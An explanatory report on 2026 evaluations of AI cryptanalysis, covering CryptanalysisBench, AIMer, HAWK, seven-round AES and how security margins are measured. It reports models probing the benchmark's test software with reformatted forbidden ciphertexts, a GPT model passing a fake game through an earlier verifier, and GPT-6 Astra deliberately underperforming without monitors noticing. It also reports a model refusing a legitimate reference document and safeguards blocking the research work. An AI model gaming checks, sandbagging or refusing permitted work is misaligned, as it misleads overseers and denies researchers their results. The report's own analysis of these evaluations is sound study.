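Fluri and colleagues also gave three models a description of the published attack. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 breaks to 45, Sonnet 5 from 37 to 40, and Mythos 5 from 42 to 44. The small gains for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 suggest that they seldom failed because they didn't know the attack. But the agents never opened the document in close to half of the tasks they solved, so some of the gain may be chance. On one scheme, Sonnet 5 mistook the document for a leaked solution and refused to use it. On another,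 it did worse with the document because it followed the published key recovery, which needs about 4,000 requests, and ran out of time. Without the document, it had forged a signature in seconds.

AIMer gives a cleaner test because the models should not have seen the efficient attack on its core function, AIM2. Alex Biryukov, Pablo García Fernández and Aleksei Udovenko published the attack in May 2026, and every training cutoff the models' developers disclosed was in January 2026 or earlier.

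AIM2 combines a secret with a public value called an initialisation vector, or IV. The attack works when someone misuses the scheme by keeping the same secret with many IVs. Each IV gives the attacker more equations about the secret, so the task gets harder as the number of IVs falls. The published paper contains two methods:

- **Linearisation**, the technique behind the XSL claim against AES, needs about 109 IVs and takes 23 minutes.
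- **Elimination** reduces the problem to a single polynomial equation with one unknown. It takes less than a minute with 127 IVs, about an hour with 15, and about 33 hours with 11.

Fluri and colleagues gave six models the same problem with about 256, 150, 25, 15 and 11 IVs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded only with 256. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 succeeded with 150 and 25 but failed with 256. GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5 never succeeded, and no model succeeded with 15 or 11.

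Every win used a form of linearisation. For the 25-IV case, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 combined pairs of equations so that the secret cancelled out, which reduced the number of IVs needed to about 24. The published paper doesn't use this trick. No model reproduced elimination, even with 150 or more IVs, where it would have taken the least computation.

This is good evidence that models can work out an elementary attack for themselves, but weaker evidence about the limits of their ability. An attack that works with 25 IVs also works with 256, because the attacker can ignore the rest, so the losses by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 at 256 must have come from mistakes in carrying out the attack. The failures with 11 IVs also reveal little, because the published method takes far longer than the test's usual two-hour limit. Results on a single scheme also don't show how much the models relied on memory for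 the other 48.

A control like this soon stops working because newer models have later knowledge cutoffs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, a month after the AIMer attack appeared. Testing that model for rediscovery would require an attack published after its cutoff.

### Faulty variants and holes in the test software

Each model had eight or nine wins that came from faulty scaling. All of them passed the automatic verifier because the attacks work on the faulty variants. For the scheme Mersenne-756839, for example, the scaling reduced one parameter but did not shrink a block of memory that depended on it.

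After failing to break a full-strength scheme, most models spent their remaining time looking for weaknesses in the test itself by probing the challenger's software. In chosen-ciphertext games, models resubmitted the forbidden challenge ciphertext with different capitalisation or extra spaces to see whether the software would fail to recognise it. GPT-5.5 was the most persistent and ran hundreds of scripted sessions to test a single idea. Opus 4.8 instead built its own copy of the scheme, tried a real attack on it and reported that it had failed.

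The separate containers make cheating harder, but they can't rule it out. As described above, a GPT model got a fake game past an earlier version of the verifier. Probing can also lower a score by using up time the model could have spent on cryptanalysis.

### Which models researchers could test

Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because both models' safeguards blocked the work, even though the instructions begin with a long explanation that the exercise is legitimate academic research. They could test Mythos 5 only because they were working with researchers at Anthropic.

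Anthropic releases its most capable models in two forms, Fable with strict safeguards and Mythos with looser ones. The same underlying model can therefore rank first as Mythos and be untestable as Fable. Mythos 5's first place doesn't establish that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in cryptanalysis, because the comparison was between Anthropic's best available model, with looser safeguards, and an OpenAI model that was no longer the newest.

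Safeguards also change over time. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that Anthropic said some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with its September models. A model could score higher after such a change without getting better at cryptanalysis.

A model may also score low because it isn't trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately do badly in tests without the company's monitors noticing. Researchers had pushed the model to evade those monitors, so the finding doesn't show that it does this on its own. A low score is still more ambiguous than a high score on a well-checked test, which is hard to fake.

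Three Anthropic researchers, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Milad Nasr, helped create the test. Carlini and Nasr also wrote the paper on seven-round AES, and the software developer Willison (2026) describes the benchmark as part of the same work. Anthropic therefore had a stake in the result, and one of its models proposed many of the scaled-down variants. The team, which also includes academic cryptographers, has released the test, so other people can rerun the attacks without trusting Anthropic. Outsiders would find it harder to reproduce Mythos 5's score because access to the model is restricted.

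### Attacks the test can't score

CryptanalysisBench counts only attacks that finish within its limits. A model that reduced the work of breaking a cipher from 2^120 operations to 2^90 would score nothing, although cryptographers would consider the reduction a major result.

A model could discover both of Anthropic's July 2026 attacks and still score no points under these rules. No computer can run the seven-round AES attack. The HAWK-256 attack is practical, but it took about 355 core-hours, while the standard rules allow 16 and even the sixteen-hour version allows only 128. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model can't advance cryptanalysis.

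Fluri and colleagues suggest expressing security games in a proof checker, so that a model could submit a proof instead of a program. This would extend the test to theoretical attacks that someone can prove correct. It would be less useful for attacks such as the one on seven-round AES, where some of the evidence is experimental.

### Puzzles, formal models and open challenges

Cybench and AICrypto measure different skills. They use problems from capture-the-flag contests, in which the organisers plant a weakness and hide a secret text, the flag, behind it. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into two secret primes. A puzzle might supply two such numbers that share a prime, just as 77 and 91 share 7. The shared prime is their greatest common divisor, and dividing each number by it gives the other prime. Someone who knows this trick can solve the puzzle in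 moments, even with enormous numbers.

Someone solving a cryptanalysis puzzle knows that it was designed to have a short solution, while a cryptanalyst studying a real cipher doesn't know whether there is one. A high score on such puzzles shows that a model can recognise and exploit known mistakes, which is useful for finding insecure software. It is much weaker evidence that the model could find a new weakness in a design that experts have already examined.

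*CrypFormBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can help with formal analysis. Formal analysis uses programs such as ProVerif and Tamarin, which search a precise description of a protocol for attacks or prove that certain attacks are impossible. Someone first has to write that description in the program's own language. For example, "the client sends a hash of n to the server" becomes `out(c, hash(n))` in ProVerif.

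The test contains 700 such descriptions in seven languages, 415 of secure schemes and 285 of insecure ones. Models have to explain them, write them from scratch, fill in missing parts, translate them between languages and repair faulty ones. The tools then check whether the result runs and gives the right verdict. Claude 3.5 scored highest of the nine models, with 48.7 out of 100. It was old when the paper appeared in July 2026, so the score is a poor guide to current ability. Even an excellent score would mainly show that a model can describe a protocol correctly. Many of these tools assume the ciphers themselves are perfect.

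Open challenges come closest to real research. The designers of Keccak, the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard, publish weakened versions and invite anyone to find collisions. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia et al., 2026) describes how a team of AI agents solved a six-round challenge that had been open for fifteen years (the full SHA-3 has 24 rounds). The agents found two 638-bit messages with the same 160-bit hash. Their attack takes the equivalent of about 2^49.5 six-round computations, while a generic collision search takes about 2^80. Anyone can check the answer in a fraction of a second by hashing both messages.

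No model could have remembered the answer, because no answer was known. But a solved challenge gives no success rate, since the researchers chose their targets and changed their methods as they went along. When the model concluded that no method would work, one of the researchers falsely told it that someone had already broken six rounds. The model then started looking again and found a new approach. The collision is genuine, but it doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

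### What AI companies measure

AI companies test their models for dangerous skills before release, and cybersecurity is one of the main areas. Recent cybersecurity tests concentrate on software bugs. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists four measures of cyber capability (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), none of which tests cryptanalysis.

OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

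- The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human help.
- The model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Neither condition mentions cryptography, and the evidence OpenAI describes consists entirely of software exploits. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit known flaws. It also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. A model could therefore reach the Critical level without any skill at cryptanalysis. A new attack on a cipher might count under the second condition if the model used it against a real target, but a theoretical attack on AES would not.

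Because Astra might have seen the ExploitBench flaws in training, OpenAI built another test set from 20 serious flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 that had become public more recently. This precaution would also help in tests of cryptanalysis, and Fluri and colleagues recommend it there, with new attacks added while they are still newer than the models' training data.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published CryptanalysisBench scores for GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1 or any later model. The July scores are therefore a lower bound on what the best models can do, and probably well below it. Unreleased Claude models have since found the quantum algorithm for structured lattices, a theoretical result that CryptanalysisBench could not have measured.

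### What a capability claim should report

In its best result, Mythos 5 broke 42 of 49 cryptographic schemes (86%), with looser safeguards and two attempts of two hours each. The schemes were weak to begin with, since all of them already had published practical attacks. About four-fifths of the model's attacks exploited the design, while some of its successes were against faulty code. Reporting only that "Mythos 5 breaks 86% of cryptographic schemes" would be misleading because it omits these details.

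A full report would also give the computing power allowed, any hints or encouragement from people, and the model's training cutoff alongside the publication dates of the known attacks. It would list the failures, separating those in which the model found no weakness from those in which it ran out of time or refused.

Evaluations should report the cost of finding an attack separately from the computation needed to run it. Liu and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on language models to obtain thirteen results on Keccak and AES, not counting the cost of the computers that ran the heaviest attacks. That figure gives some indication of how cheaply researchers can now search for attacks, but it has no bearing on the security of the schemes. Security depends on how much computation an attacker would need, which is 2^49.5 computations for the six-round collision and a different number for each of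 the other targets.

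## Whether AI speeds up cryptanalysis

Cheaper searches for attacks don't automatically mean faster progress. Acceleration could mean a change in any of three quantities:

1. The number of verified results per year.
2. The cost of each verified result, in money and working hours, with failed searches included.
3. The lead time, which is how much later the result would have appeared without AI.

AI can make attacks cheaper to find without increasing the number verified each year or finding them much sooner than people would. Suppose specialists can check 20 claimed attacks a year, and models raise the number of claims from 20 to 200. Each attack may cost far less to find, but the field still verifies only 20 a year. A model might also find an attack for $50 the day before a person publishes the same one, while a $10 million search might find an attack that people would have missed for another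 twenty years.

### Finding time and checking time

Anthropic gave unusually detailed figures for its two attacks of July 2026:

| | HAWK | Seven-round AES |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the attack | About 60 hours, including development and verification | About a week |
| Model use, at the price developers pay | About $100,000 | About $100,000 |
| Checking | Within the 60 hours | Several hundred hours of people's time, over nearly a month |

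Several agents worked at once during the 60 hours spent on HAWK, and spending averaged about $1,700 an hour, so the time is not comparable to 60 hours of one person's work. In the AES work, the model produced a billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 million words. Reading them all would take one person about 25 years of full-time work, so people could realistically check only selected claims.

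Checking the HAWK attack was quick compared with discovering it. One run takes under four hours, about a sixteenth of the project's total time. HAWK's designers also reviewed the mathematics, but Anthropic doesn't say how long that took.

For AES, checking took longer than discovery. Two people working 40 hours a week for four weeks put in 320 hours, nearly twice the 168 hours in the week of discovery and more than four times the three days it took to reach the central idea. Nasr and Carlini likewise say the model took tens of hours to produce that idea and they took hundreds to validate it.

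The AES attack took about one week to find and about four to check, so instant checking would have saved more time than instant discovery. Nasr and Carlini estimate that automatic checking would have let them produce the paper about ten times faster, and they want cryptographers to formalise their attack techniques so that programs can check the attacks.

The several hundred hours included preparing the paper and learning enough cryptanalysis to judge the result, so specialists might have needed much less time. The ratio therefore depends partly on the checkers' expertise.

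### What the people contributed

The person who directed the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Most of the human input was project management, such as advising the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use. Two agents developed the key idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until both agreed. Straznickas and Weis describe the human contribution as mainly directing, organising and verifying the AI's work.

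The AES researchers had long experience in computer security but were not experts in cryptography. In their first runs, the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the scaffold to look for new ideas and made some progress on six rounds.

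Next, the researcher asked, "why not do aes-128 r7?" Over the following three days, the model received only three more substantive messages. The first told it to stop searching for simple attacks, the second rejected its plan to switch to another cipher, and the third repeated that the goal was not low-hanging fruit. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* points out that the model didn't independently decide to study AES or to publish a result.

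These messages contained no technical help, but the search might have ended without them. Far more people could write such messages than could attack AES themselves. With AI, the number of people who can look for attacks may therefore grow much faster than the number who can check them.

Outsiders could not repeat either search to test how much the prompts mattered. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* noted in July that the model was not publicly available.

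### Would people have found the HAWK attack anyway?

Daniël van Gent remarked that only one modest step was missing, which suggests a short lead time. Léo Ducas told Leiden University that the last step is often easier because people know where they want to go, and that finding the right direction is harder. By this account, people had done the harder part. He added that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

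Leiden University doesn't name that person. There are two candidates, both with results that appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. One is Hengyi Luo, who had helped find the earlier HAWK symmetry in 2024. The other is the paper by Mureau and Pellet-Mary, dated 30 July. Both reduce key recovery to the shortest vector problem in the same number of dimensions, so it makes little difference which one Leiden University meant. The table compares the largest problem the solver has to handle in each proved reduction:

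| Reduction | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducas's earlier algorithm | 257 | 513 | 1,025 |
| Luo; Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 193 | 385 | 769 |
| Straznickas and Weis, with Claude | 129 | 257 | 513 |

The other researchers' attacks reduced the dimension by exactly half as much as Claude's. By the simplified count used earlier for HAWK-256, one solver call for HAWK-512 falls from 2^150 to 2^112 with their attacks and to 2^75 with Claude's. Even the weaker attacks might have been enough to make HAWK unviable. Its degree n has to be a power of two, so the designers would probably have had to double it to make up for even a modest loss of security.

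Mureau and Pellet-Mary's work was probably well advanced before the announcement, since they submitted their paper only two days later. They also wrote a program for the last part of the attack and tested it on small examples. Their method extends to a wider family of lattices than HAWK's, though with a smaller benefit.

Other people were also working on HAWK. In the thread *Revised Digital Signature Scheme* on NIST's mailing list, Cong Ling mentioned a paper on HAWK and another scheme, DEFI, that he, Markus Kirschmer and Ali Sadreddin had submitted in February 2026. Ling also co-wrote two other papers. One presented the "guessing game" attack, which appeared in June and turned out to rest on a false assumption, and the other might have led to another reduction in dimension. After Anthropic's announcement, he wrote that AI had outpaced his team on both.

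On the other hand, the missing step had been available to anyone for more than a year. Van Gent and Pulles submitted their paper on 22 May 2025, and Pulles presented it that September at NIST's conference on post-quantum standards. Nobody published the stronger attack in the fourteen months after the paper was submitted, although its likely value was clear, so the step may have been hard to see even if it looks modest in hindsight.

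So the lead time was probably very short for a substantial weakening of HAWK, and is unknown for the full result. The practical value of that lead time depends on NIST's schedule. NIST expected the third round to last about two years, so people could have found the attack months later and still stopped HAWK before it became a standard.

The 2013 attack on AES had remained the fastest of its kind for thirteen years before AI improved on it, but that doesn't show how much longer people would have taken to find the same idea. Bao and colleagues submitted their own improvement to the 2013 attack, based on the same property of the S-box, one day after Anthropic's announcement.

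### Searches that found nothing

Researchers rarely publish failed searches, so nobody knows how often models succeed at this work. Anthropic's edited record of the run that produced the central AES idea is an exception. Before that run, automated workers had tested about 200 variants of known attacks on six-round AES. None improved on the best published attack in data, time or memory.

The workers had also recorded twelve results that passed tests on three random keys, but none beat the published attacks on six or seven rounds. Many of them documented dead ends. One showed that a family of attacks would need at least 2^128 operations against seven rounds, which is no better than trying every key. Another corrected an error in the workers' instructions, which gave the complexity of a classic seven-round attack as 2^69 instead of about 2^120. Such findings can save later researchers time,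 but they rarely lead to a paper.

The successful run had 30 processor cores and 24 hours. Its instructions were to invent a new kind of attack on six rounds without using large precomputed tables as the main approach. The idea it found ended up improving a seven-round attack that depends on such a table, so the run would count as a failure if judged only by its original goal.

Anthropic's July account also reports several later findings. The most striking is a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of the cipher LEA. It needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted plaintexts, while the best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs. The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, and improved attacks on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. The account omits how many other ciphers the team tried and which ones resisted attack.

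The cost per result is also unknown without the number of attempts. If each search costs $100,000 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $1 million. It is unclear whether the $100,000 for AES includes the early runs that found nothing.

Human cryptanalysts also leave most of their failures unpublished. Unusually, Chevignard and Mureau (2025) published a paper, subtitled "How Not to Break Module-LIP", on why a promising approach would not work on HAWK. A fair comparison between people and models would have to include the failures of both.

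### Evidence from other researchers

AI can also speed up the testing of other people's claims. Saarinen spent about 48 hours and a few hundred prompts implementing much of the "guessing game" attack on HAWK with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries with n = 8 and in none of 51 with n = 16. A quantity linked to the number of tries needed grew about 360-fold when n doubled. The attack's inventors had predicted growth in proportion to n³, which would be an eightfold increase. Saarinen still had to plan the work and test it in small steps, and found that models can't reliably do anything very advanced from a single prompt.

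Saarinen estimates that AI speeds up programming fivefold. Implementing each of three new cryptographic schemes took one or two weeks with AI. The estimate is an experienced researcher's judgement, but nobody built the same programs without AI for comparison.

Saarinen's AI experiments also led to an attack that solved five public challenges based on McEliece, an encryption scheme whose public key disguises an error-correcting code. The challenges came from a contest that the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates ran in 2023–24. The highest-numbered challenge solved before the deadline was TII-83. The new attack solved TII-252 in about six minutes on a laptop.

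The jump from 83 to 252 exaggerates the progress, because the numbers measure how much work a naive search would take. The same program solved TII-129 in four and a half hours on a server. The attack works only for particular parameters and doesn't break Classic McEliece, the standardised version. It also extends a method by other cryptographers, and several other new attacks on McEliece appeared in 2026, so comparing the records of 2024 and 2026 would credit AI with all of that progress.

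Preprint counts show no surge up to the summer of 2026. The Cryptology ePrint Archive numbers its papers in sequence each year. It had reached 1,095 by 11 June 2025, when Chevignard and Mureau submitted their paper, and 1,318 by 25 June 2026, when Nelson and colleagues submitted theirs. That is about 6.8 papers a day in 2025 and 7.5 in 2026, an increase of 11%. These counts cover all of cryptography, so the number of papers on attacks could have grown much faster or not at all. More papers also wouldn't necessarily mean more verified results.

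### How to measure acceleration

A randomised trial could measure how AI affects the number of results and the money and time needed to produce them. The organisers would choose the targets in advance and assign them at random to teams of similar skill, some with AI and some without. Specialists would check every claimed attack without knowing whether the team had used AI. The organisers would publish the outcome for every target, along with the money and hours spent finding and checking attacks.

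The trial would have to be large because new attacks are rare. Suppose teams without AI improved the best known attack on 5% of their targets, and teams with AI on 15%. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 140 targets per group, or 280 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. CryptanalysisBench has only 191 schemes. At $100,000 per target, the models would cost $14 million for the AI group. Cheaper searches might be enough, since Liu and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on models for their thirteen results on Keccak and AES. Recruiting could be harder than paying for the models, because the teams without AI would have to give up tools that many of them now use every day.

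Measuring lead time requires a different kind of study, because once an attack is public, nobody can observe when people would have found it independently. Researchers could take recent attacks published by people and give a model only earlier literature. If the model found an attack using only papers available two years before the attack was published, that would suggest a possible lead time of two years. As in the AIMer test, the model's training data would have to end before the attack appeared.

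Evidence about the July attacks may be easier to get. Luo, Mureau and Pellet-Mary, and Bao's team probably have dated drafts and code, which could show how far each had got before 28 July and whether they had used AI themselves.

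## How far an attack moves the security estimate

Faster cryptanalysis matters to a scheme's users only if it lowers the work needed to break the version they use. Most of the attacks that AI models found in 2026 apply to shortened or scaled-down versions. How much they matter for the full scheme depends largely on the security margin its designers left.

### Rounds in reserve

A cipher's security margin is usually counted as the number of rounds that the best attacks don't reach. AES-128 has a margin of three because the best attacks reach seven of its ten rounds.

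A count of rounds hides how unevenly the work grows:

| Rounds of AES-128 | Work for the best known attack |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 2^16 |
| 6 | about 2^40 |
| 7 | about 2^90 to 2^99, depending on the data available |
| 8 | about 2^125 |
| 10 | about 2^126 |
| Exhaustive search | 2^128 |

Adding a sixth round multiplies the work by about 17 million, and adding a seventh by at least a quadrillion. Further rounds can add little more, because by then the attacks are nearly as slow as trying every key.

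The work rises sharply with each extra round because AES mixes its data so quickly. Suppose an attacker knows a pattern that survives the middle of the cipher and wants to check it by working back from the ciphertext to a single byte. Going back one round means guessing one key byte (8 bits), two rounds takes five bytes (40 bits), and three takes 21 (168 bits), which is more than the whole 128-bit key. Cleverer attacks reduce these numbers, but with enough rounds they also take more work than trying every key.

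The figures for eight and ten rounds come from a method that Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published in 2011. It still tries every possible key, but saves about three-quarters of the work by sharing part of the calculation between similar keys. Counting this method would reduce the margin of AES-128 to zero, but cryptographers normally leave it out because similar savings are possible against many ciphers and hardly depend on the number of rounds.

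A security margin also applies to only one kind of attack. In November 2026 Liu and colleagues reported a collision for a hash function built from seven-round AES, which their program found in 9.17 seconds on a laptop. The AES key in that construction is public, and the attacker only has to find two inputs with the same output. The nine-second figure therefore applies only to the hash function, and recovering a secret key from seven-round AES still takes about 2^90 operations.

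### Comparing margins between ciphers

For their benchmark, Fluri and colleagues collected the best attacks on shortened versions of several well-known ciphers. ChaCha protects a lot of web traffic, and all the others except AES are small ciphers, mostly for cheap devices:

| Cipher | Key length | Rounds attacked | Data | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 128 bits | 7 of 10 | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
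| ChaCha | 256 bits | 7 of 20 | 2^127.7 | 2^148.2 | not given |
| Present-80 | 80 bits | 29 of 31 | 2^63.93 | 2^78.87 | 2^71 |
| Katan-32 | 80 bits | 124 of 254 | 2^31 | 2^76 | 2^38 |
| Simon-32/64 | 64 bits | 23 of 32 | 2^31.19 | 2^61.84 | not given |
| Speck-32/64 | 64 bits | 14 of 22 | 2^30.26 | 2^60.58 | 2^36 |
| Skinny-64/64 | 64 bits | 17 of 32 | 2^59.5 | 2^61.8 | 2^49.6 |

The AES row predates Anthropic's balanced attack, which lowers all three figures to about 2^96. Another attack on ChaCha covers slightly more rounds, seven and a half, but takes more work.

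Neither the number of rounds left nor the percentage is enough to rank these ciphers. Present has only two rounds left, but the attack on it saves just over half the work of exhaustive search and needs 2^63.93 of the 2^64 possible blocks. As with MISTY1, an attacker with that much data would hardly need the key, because they could look up most blocks. The attack on ChaCha leaves 13 rounds untouched but saves far more work, about 108 bits compared with exhaustive search. It is also impractical, because nobody could carry out the 2^148 operations it needs.

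A wide margin may also mean that few people have tried to break the cipher. Ballet won a Chinese national cipher competition that ran from 2018 to 2020, but few cryptographers outside China studied it. Pelizzola and Visconti (2026) published what they describe as the first classical key-recovery attacks on it. They also found explicit trails covering up to 16 rounds, where the designers had given only a bound for nine. Attacks on all rounds of ChiLow, a newer cipher for embedded systems, already beat exhaustive search. AI models could change security estimates fastest for ciphers like these, since their margins have been tested the least.

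### What 2^105 plaintexts would take

Large exponents are easier to picture as hardware. Anthropic's main attack on seven-round AES needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. Each is 16 (2^4) bytes long, so together they take up 2^109 bytes, or about 6.5 × 10^32. Storing them would take 22 billion billion 30-terabyte hard drives, or about 2.6 billion for every person alive.

The attacker could process the data in batches and discard most of it, but the attack's table would still hold about 2^90 blocks, enough to fill 660 trillion of the same drives.

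A billion parallel connections, each running at the terabyte per second assumed in *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, would cut the time needed to send the data from 20 trillion years to about 20,000. The victim would also have to keep the same key throughout. Common ways of using AES begin to leak information after roughly 2^64 blocks under one key, so well-designed systems change keys long before that. This attack needs two trillion times 2^64 blocks.

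Even if computation were free, nobody could carry out the attack.

### Thirteen rounds of LEA and six of Serpent

The two attacks that Anthropic mentioned in July alongside its main results need much less data and computation. Claude's attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, uses at most about 17 gigabytes of plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic compared it with an earlier 13-round attack that needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work.

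That comparison seems to be out of date. Chen, Bao and Yu, in *Differential-Linear Approximation Semi-Unconstrained Searching and Partition Tree*, had already attacked 17 rounds of LEA using 2^70.9 chosen plaintexts and 2^82.9 time. Their method follows a difference through the first part of the cipher, measures the middle part by experiment, and uses a linear approximation for the rest. Their attack covers four more rounds than Anthropic's baseline and needs fewer plaintexts and less time, so the advance over human work is probably smaller than Anthropic's comparison implies.

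LEA's security margin was seven rounds before Claude's attack and is still seven. The attack raised the number of rounds that can be broken in practice, which is useful to know but doesn't affect anyone who uses all 24 rounds.

Serpent was a finalist in the competition that produced AES. Claude recovered keys in practice from a version reduced to six of its 32 rounds. Anthropic says published attacks on six rounds needed more than 2^70 pairs and 2^90 decryptions. Theoretical attacks on Serpent had already reached 12 rounds, so its security margin has not changed either.

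Anthropic promised full results for LEA after further study. It still had to determine exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and how the method extends to 14 rounds. No full paper on either attack appears to have come out by early December 2026, so outsiders can't rerun the attacks, even though both require little enough computation to do so.

### Do attacks only get better?

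Cryptographers like to say that attacks only get better. People often use the saying to argue that any attack on a shortened cipher threatens the full one. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The work needed for the best known attack on a given version never goes up.
2. Attacks on a few rounds lead in time to attacks on more rounds.
3. This continues until an attack covers the whole cipher.
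4. So an attack on a shortened version is an early warning of a full break.

The work required by the best known attack never goes up, almost by definition, because an attack that works remains available. It can fall abruptly, as when the six-round Keccak collision cut it by about 30 bits in one step. But an estimate of that work goes up when an attack turns out to be wrong, as happened with the impossible trails on SKINNY and the dual attacks on lattices.

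The premise about reaching more rounds is weaker. In 2000, the year NIST chose AES, Niels Ferguson and colleagues attacked seven rounds of AES-128 in about 2^120 time, using nearly every possible block. The time fell to 2^99 in 2013 and to about 2^90 in 2026. Cryptographers and one AI model have therefore made the seven-round attack about 2^30 times faster in 26 years, but they have not attacked more than seven rounds except with the shared-calculation method of 2011.

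Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about extending attacks from one round to the next. Their agents break a small version first and then extend the attack, because a successful run confirms that the model has the cipher's details right and has counted its degrees of freedom correctly. This makes a derivation for the next version more trustworthy, but it doesn't guarantee that a feasible attack exists. Fluri and colleagues warn that a technique for a weakened scheme may not carry over to the full one, as the jumps in the AES table illustrate. Claude's seven-round technique, for instance, can't remove a second key byte from the guessing.

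MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions, were broken after years of partial results, but full breaks are rare. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) names RC4, designed in 1987, as the last cipher to suffer a catastrophic break, and SHA-1, from 1995, as the last hash function to suffer a big break. AES and SHA-2 came later and have held up. Their designers had learned from the earlier failures, so MD5's history is a poor guide to how AES will fare.

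A weaker form of the argument holds. A new attack is a warning if it reaches more rounds than earlier attacks, or if it introduces a technique that can still be improved. A faster attack on the same number of rounds is much weaker evidence.

Aumasson argues that many ciphers have more rounds than they need. Designers choose the number of rounds when they know least about a cipher, and hardly anyone lowers it later. In 2019 he proposed cutting ChaCha from 20 rounds to 8, SHA-3 from 24 to 10 and AES-128 from 10 to 9. ChaCha would then run 2.5 times as fast.

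The results of 2026 don't refute him. The six-round collision was on a smaller relative of SHA-3, and it would leave four of the ten rounds he proposed unbroken. Eight rounds of ChaCha would be only half a round beyond the deepest attack, but that attack needs far too much computation to be practical. His evidence, however, is two decades of work by a small number of people. If models greatly increase the effort spent on the same ciphers, that record becomes a less reliable guide to the next two decades. Extra rounds protect against that risk and take little computation, and users who already have them have little reason to give them up.

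### Schemes with no rounds to spare

Public-key schemes have no comparable rounds, so their designers add security by choosing larger numbers or more dimensions. This helps as long as attacks become much slower at larger sizes. If someone finds a fast way to solve the underlying mathematical problem, a larger key may not help at all.

Rainbow was one of two candidates in NIST's post-quantum competition that failed in 2022. It was a signature scheme whose public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns. The signer knows a hidden layered structure that makes the equations easy to solve. Ward Beullens found a better way to exploit the layers and recovered keys for the smallest version in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. His attack also weakened the larger versions, but breaking them remained impractical. Rainbow's designers could have repaired it by moving to larger sizes, which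 would have made its already large keys even larger.

SIKE hid its secret in a map between two elliptic curves. So that both sides could arrive at the same key, each also published where its map sent certain points. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven realised that they could use a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret from these points. Tech Monitor's *Vulnerabilities reported in post-quantum encryption algorithm* reports that their attack took under an hour on an ordinary computer.

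The attack broke the version of SIKE meant to be as hard to break as AES-128 in an hour, or about 2^42 operations at a billion operations per second. It broke the largest version, meant to match AES-256, in less than a day, or about 2^46 operations. The designers had expected the larger size to add about 128 bits of security, but it added only four or five against this attack, so no practical increase in size could have made SIKE secure in that form.

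Both schemes had survived several years of public review before they were broken, with no warning comparable to the slow progress of attacks through the rounds of AES. A single paper broke SIKE, which until then had been a serious candidate.

### One attack, several bit counts

Readers need to know what the figures measure before they can judge how much security a scheme has lost. Lattice attacks are especially confusing because people convert the same attack into bits of security in several ways.

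The hardest part of such an attack is solving the shortest vector problem in b dimensions. The simplest rule, Core-SVP, estimates the work as 2^(0.292b) for an ordinary computer and 2^(0.265b) for a quantum one. It counts a single call to the solver and leaves out memory and all smaller factors. For the HAWK-256 attack, where b is 129, the formula for an ordinary computer gives about 2^38, which is Anthropic's published figure. Other models count logic gates, and some include every call to the solver.

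Here are four figures for Claude's attack on HAWK-512:

| What the estimate counts | Result |
|---|---|
| One call to the solver, by the simple rule | 2^75 |
| Logic gates in one call | 2^86 |
| Gates in the whole attack, by the designers' heuristic method | about 2^81 |
| Gates in the whole attack, with the proved limit on calls | at most 2^108 |

The heuristic total is lower than the gate count for one call because it assumes that smaller blocks will be enough. The Hacker News reported this total alongside the old estimate of 2^150. Those two figures can be compared because both count gates over a whole attack, but 2^75 is in a different unit and shouldn't be compared with 2^150.

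A gate count also has to be compared with another gate count. One AES encryption takes roughly 2^15 gates, so NIST estimates that an exhaustive search for an AES-128 key takes about 2^143. The estimate for HAWK-512 used to be seven bits above that figure and is now at least 35 bits below it. For the smallest version of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, the designers estimated 2^118 by the simple rule and about 2^151 in gates. The gate count puts Kyber eight bits above AES-128, but comparing 118 with AES's 128-bit key length would wrongly put it ten bits below.

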